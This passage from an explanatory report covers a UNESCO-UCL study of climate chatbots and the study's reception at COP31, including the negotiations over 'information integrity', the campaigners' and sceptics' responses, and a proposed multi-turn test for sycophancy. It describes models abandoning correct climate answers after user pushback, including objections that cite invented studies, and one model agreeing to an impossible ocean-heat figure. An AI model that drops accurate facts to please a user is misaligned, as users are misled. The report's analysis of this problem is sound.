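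When a model simply gives in to a user on a climate fact, it therefore probably does more to undo a correction than to strengthen the user's false belief. Giving in is more likely to strengthen the belief if the user already distrusts anyone who disagrees, or if the model also argues for the false claim. A single exchange probably has a modest effect, which may fade within weeks. Repeated agreement could have a larger effect, but Schäfer and colleagues found little evidence on long-term use outside experiments.

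None of these experiments measured what happens to people's beliefs when a chatbot corrects a climate falsehood and then withdraws the correction. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who believe such a falsehood and letting them dispute the correction. The chatbot would maintain the correction with one group, withdraw it without argument with a second, and withdraw it while offering arguments for the falsehood with a third. Everyone would get an accurate explanation at the end. Measuring beliefs before that explanation would show whether withdrawing the correction had strengthened them, and measuring again a month later would show whether the explanation had undone any such effect.

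## How governments, campaigners and sceptics received the report

UNESCO presented the study in the second week of COP31, when governments were arguing over whether UN climate texts should mention information integrity. Campaigners had been pressing for the term since the conference opened, and Saudi Arabia had been resisting it since before the study appeared.

### The UN programme behind the study

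Brazil, the UN and UNESCO announced the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change at the 2024 summit of the G20 group of large economies, according to Wrobleski (2026) in *Na COP31, a informação também está em disputa*, an opinion article on the Brazilian news site InfoAmazonia. A year later, at COP30 in Belém, ten countries signed the Belém Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change. The Initiative drafted the declaration, according to a press release from the International Panel on the Information Environment, IPIE (2025), a scientific organisation and founding member of the Initiative. The panel reported that governments in Belém also wanted practical help, including digital literacy programmes and options for regulating misleading environmental claims.

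The Initiative issued its Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity on 13 November 2026, three days before the study came out. In them, the Initiative asks AI companies to assess how their systems affect climate information and to publish the findings, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026). Companies should also disclose their energy use and carbon, water and land footprints, and states should write information integrity into their national AI strategies and climate plans. IANS's *COP31* (2026) adds that the Priorities cover advertisers, researchers, journalists and funders, and address the reliability of both the information AI gives people and information about AI's own climate impact.

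The Priorities are guidance, so a company can ignore them. It could also follow them and still miss the weakness the UCL team found. Suppose a company asks its model 1,000 textbook questions once each and publishes a score of 92%. It has assessed its system and disclosed the result, but the model might abandon a third of those answers as soon as a user objected. Only a multi-turn test would catch that, and UN News's summary of the Priorities includes no such requirement.

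The co-chairs support the Priorities by citing a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text. The warning describes the invented references in *CLINB* well, but it applies less to the pushback result because the models in the UCL study gave the right answer first and then dropped it.

COP31 also had an Antalya AI Pledge. A photograph with the UN News article on the study shows the pledge's banner, which carries the logos of Green Digital Action and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. BusinessGreen's article on the study, *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), lists the pledge among its topics. Green Digital Action is an ITU programme on digital technology and the environment, so the pledge probably concerns AI's energy use or its role in cutting emissions more than chatbot accuracy. This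 is only an inference from the logos, because the UN News article doesn't explain what signatories promise.

### Support outside the negotiating rooms

Several countries made new commitments on information integrity during the conference. Fabre (2026) lists them in *COP31 : les États s'engagent contre la désinformation climatique* for QuotaClimat, a French campaign group that had lobbied for them. Australia, which shared the COP31 presidency with Türkiye, joined the Global Initiative. Colombia signed the Belém Declaration, bringing the number of signatories to 29, about one in seven parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). South Africa, which in June had been reluctant even to use the term "information integrity", set up a working group and a national strategy. France announced a national plan, and Germany promised a national roadmap and €2 million for the fund that pays for the Initiative's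 research and awareness campaigns.

The timing doesn't support reading these promises as a response to the study. UN News reported the German money on 13 November, before the launch, and Fabre describes campaigners spending a week persuading governments one at a time.

There were also more events on the subject. Fabre counted at least 28 between 9 and 18 November, compared with 13 at the whole of COP30. Lazzeri (2026), a campaigner, declared in the 18 November newsletter *The only point of no return we wanted to reach* that there was "no going back". That was a reasonable view of the events and signatures, but progress in the negotiated texts was reversed the next day.

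### How the negotiated texts changed

In UN climate drafts, square brackets mark wording that some countries have not accepted. Negotiators can keep, change or delete it until the last minute. The first draft of the cover decision, the conference's overall political statement, mentioned information integrity in paragraph 45. *Big Tech “Selling Us Hope While Hiding The Harms From Us”*, a 17 November newsletter from the coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), quotes the paragraph in full. The table combines the newsletter's account with those of Fabre and Wrobleski.

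| Text | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Cover decision | 16 November: science and information integrity are "essential to climate action" | 19 November: no mention of information integrity |
| Action plan on education and public access to information | By 18 November: proposals against disinformation, nearly all in brackets | 19 November: no measures against disinformation |
| Research and observation of the climate | June: a whole paragraph on information integrity | By 18 November: one mention, in a passage on open science |

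Paragraph 45 would have changed little by itself. It recognised the importance of information integrity, stressed the need to protect the people who defend it, and called on everyone to keep promoting it. CAAD pointed out that the paragraph had no mandate or means of enforcement, and suggested moving the subject into the Action for Climate Empowerment (ACE) track.

ACE covers education, training, public awareness, participation, access to information and international cooperation. Countries and organisations carry out its action plan, so the plan's wording can lead to funded activities. The plan runs out in 2026, and governments were in Antalya to renew it.

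The European Union proposed that the new plan cover misinformation, disinformation and the denial of science, protect people on the front line, and refer to the IPCC. Norway, the UK and Iceland backed the proposal, followed by Brazil and Mexico. Saudi Arabia wanted brackets around "information integrity" wherever it appeared. It also objected to "best available science", a phrase from the Paris Agreement, and told the meeting that science can sometimes be biased, according to Fabre. The Holy See called "information integrity" vague, though governments had already accepted the term in a decision in Belém.

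The Holy See had a point, because the UN's definition describes an environment in which people can find accurate information but doesn't specify who decides what is accurate. That hardly matters for the cause of current warming, where the evidence is overwhelming, but it matters more for a question such as whether two policies overlap, where the UCL team's answer key came from one simulator.

The Saudi remark is true of individual studies but much less persuasive as an objection to the IPCC, which compares thousands of studies partly so that no single one has too much influence. In the research track, the Arab Group argued that no single body could represent science. Chile's suggestion to name the IPCC as an example of the best available science would have met that objection. In the ACE text, a Chinese proposal did get the IPCC mentioned without brackets.

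The accounts of these meetings come mostly from people with a stake in them. CAAD took its report from QuotaClimat, which helps run the coalition's lobbying at international talks, so the two count as one source. Wrobleski also supports the cause, but gives a separate account of the outcome. He says the measures against disinformation were removed from the ACE plan because Russia, Saudi Arabia and Paraguay opposed them, and that an initiative to protect journalists became weaker.

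The cover decision may have lost its paragraph partly because the presidency was condensing the text, and not only because of opposition. The first version, UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026) of 16 November, has three separate paragraphs commending countries for submitting climate plans, long-term strategies and adaptation plans. The second, UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026) of 19 November, merges them into one. A paragraph that created no duties was an obvious one to cut, especially if a few countries disliked it.

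### What the conference adopted

In the end, the whole cover decision failed. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, and it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put more of the blame on the EU. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses on finance. Neither account lists information integrity among the causes of the collapse. Paragraph 45 would have failed with the rest of the text even if it had survived the second draft.

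The closing session on 22 November adopted many separate decisions. Chatterjee and Kung list the main ones, including those on climate finance, adaptation and just transition. They also list the items on which governments failed to agree. ACE is in neither list, so the lists don't show whether it has a new action plan. If governments adopted the version of 19 November unchanged, the plan contains no measures against disinformation. If they left the item unfinished, it would automatically go on the next session's agenda under the convention's draft rules of procedure.

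UN climate conferences decide by consensus, which gives a few determined opponents great power over wording that most countries regard as secondary. Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the EU will propose changes to this system. Deciding by vote would probably have helped information integrity more than any new study of chatbots could.

Nothing in these texts or in the accounts of how they changed suggests that the UNESCO-UCL report had any effect. Paragraph 45 mentioned neither the report nor AI. The draft containing it is timed 12:40 on 16 November, the day of the launch, so its drafters must have been working on it before the findings were public. UNESCO staff could have shared results with delegates in advance, but there is no evidence that they did. The dispute was about the standing of climate science in general. On 14 November, for example, Russia,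 India and the Arab Group had a passage on how to limit warming to 1.5°C removed from the research text, according to Fabre.

### What campaigners and UNESCO drew from the study

CAAD cited the study as a reason to protect the public from "AI harms". Its summary repeats the misreading of "eight in ten" as a share of models. It also merges results from separate tests, so the models that gave way to users appear to be the same ones that then scored 75% on judging evidence.

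With these errors corrected, the study still gives campaigners a reasonable argument for compulsory testing. Companies have known about sycophancy for years, customers can't easily measure it, and the report doesn't break down its pushback results by model. A rule that made companies publish such results would fill that gap. The study gives much weaker support for punishing companies when a chatbot states a climate falsehood. It doesn't show how often that happens to real users, and in this experiment the model had given the correct answer first.

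Verdadero told UN News that people should trust science and experts more than AI models, which "aren't there yet". Global Issues also quotes her advising people to use a model as one source among several and to check its facts.

The advice to trust experts is sensible, though the study didn't test whether they are more reliable than chatbots. No public account gives a score for human experts on the policy questions or the evidence task. In the one reported comparison with people, climate scientists judged the models' explanations to be on a par with PhD-level work. The case for experts has to rest on other grounds, such as that they publish their methods, correct each other and can lose their reputations. Most people can't ask a climate scientist a question, so for them trusting experts means reading what experts have written, and a chatbot that links to an IPCC summary could help them find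 it.

Thornhill Verma (2026) wrote in *AI chatbots drop climate facts under pressure*, published by a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, that the province's new climate plan would face the "same pressure test". The study's test of policy pairs fits this case better than its pushback test, since a climate plan normally combines measures that may overlap.

### The sceptics' argument

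Sceptics of mainstream climate science saw the report as a complaint that AI models did not follow the UN's line on climate. Worrall (2026) expressed this view in a headline on the website Watts Up With That, *United Nations Complains AI Models are Not Adhering to their Climate Brainwashing*. The Pirate's Cove blog post *UN Has Hissy Fit Over AI Giving Wrongthink Answers On Climate Doom* (2026) quotes at length from an article on the American right-wing site Breitbart that says UNESCO is complaining that chatbots are too willing to abandon climate "dogma".

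The sceptics' mockery has a serious argument behind it. A model learns from what people and institutions have published, and its developers then train it to prefer some answers to others. Its first answer could therefore reflect the dominant opinion instead of the balance of evidence. If a few objections make the model reconsider, that opinion may have been less secure than it sounded. UNESCO, which runs a programme to promote one account of the climate, also has an interest in describing every departure from that account as an error.

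The first part of this is possible in principle. The rest depends on what a concession means, and the experiment's design settles that. The researchers disputed only answers that matched the established science, and some of their objections cited evidence they had made up. An invented study contains no information about the sun or carbon dioxide, so a model that accepts one has learned nothing about either.

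A concession is evidence for the user's view only if models concede more often to users who are right than to users who are wrong. Hu and Qu's small models adopted wrong suggestions slightly more often than correct ones, so their concessions didn't support the user's view. The result can be different when a model can check the answer. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, because it redid the sums. A chatbot's concession in an argument about the climate is therefore better evidence if the chatbot checked the claim before conceding.

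Models also give way to people who exaggerate global warming. In EcoEval, one model agreed that the oceans had absorbed 180% of the planet's extra heat. Such concessions are poor evidence that models secretly doubt global warming, because the same reasoning would imply that this model secretly believes the oceans can absorb more heat than there is.

The evidence on the cause of warming doesn't depend on chatbots. For example, the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, a pattern that greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not.

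Sceptics have a stronger case when they suspect that the UN looks for errors in only one direction. UN News chose as its example a false claim that plays down the role of carbon dioxide. Tamang found that models often overstate climate impacts compared with the IPCC's experts, but that kind of error got little attention in Antalya. The UCL team could respond by adding to its tests a user who insists, for instance, that warming will end human life by 2050. If models gave way to that user too, they would be just as unreliable, and sceptics would have as much reason as UNESCO to object.

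Breitbart's account also gets the experiment wrong. The article says UNESCO claimed that chatbots were too willing to back away from the climate movement's "policy preferences" under repeated questioning, and then cites the 33.8% score on pairs of policies. In the study, the disputed answers concerned established science, and most concessions followed a single objection. The policy questions involved no pushback, and they asked how policies would affect the temperature, not whether anyone should adopt them.

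The same article quotes a passage from the report that gives "whether a carbon tax will reduce projected warming" as an example of a question about a single policy. If that wording is typical, the single-policy questions were easy, because a model could get them right by always giving the same answer. But the example may only be shorthand for a more demanding question, and we would need the wording of the full set to know.

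A different objection concerns regulation. Two months before the study, Worrall (2026) argued in *UN Tries to Insert itself into Calls for AI Regulation* that established AI companies use red tape to "raise the drawbridge" against new competitors. The study provides no evidence on whether they do, but the concern applies to any attempt to turn the Priorities into law, because an elaborate assessment costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and the large one can spread the cost over far more customers.

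A test for sycophancy can be simple. Two hundred questions with three objections each would require at most 800 replies from a model, which even a small company could afford. UNESCO and UCL could reduce the cost further by publishing their questions and objections, ideally holding some back so that developers could not train their models on the whole test.

### The United States

The United States announced in July 2025, 16 months before the study appeared, that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, so the withdrawal was not a judgment on the study. President Trump's attack on the IPCC, which made the headline of Carbon Brief's briefing on 24 November, was not a judgment on the study either, but it suggests that his administration would give little weight to an appeal to the IPCC's authority.

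UNESCO has never had the power to regulate the American companies that make many of the most widely used chatbots, and the US withdrawal will soon end its formal link with the government that does. Companies will meet its requests for better data in Swahili or published assessments only if they see an interest in doing so, or if other governments make it a condition of doing business.
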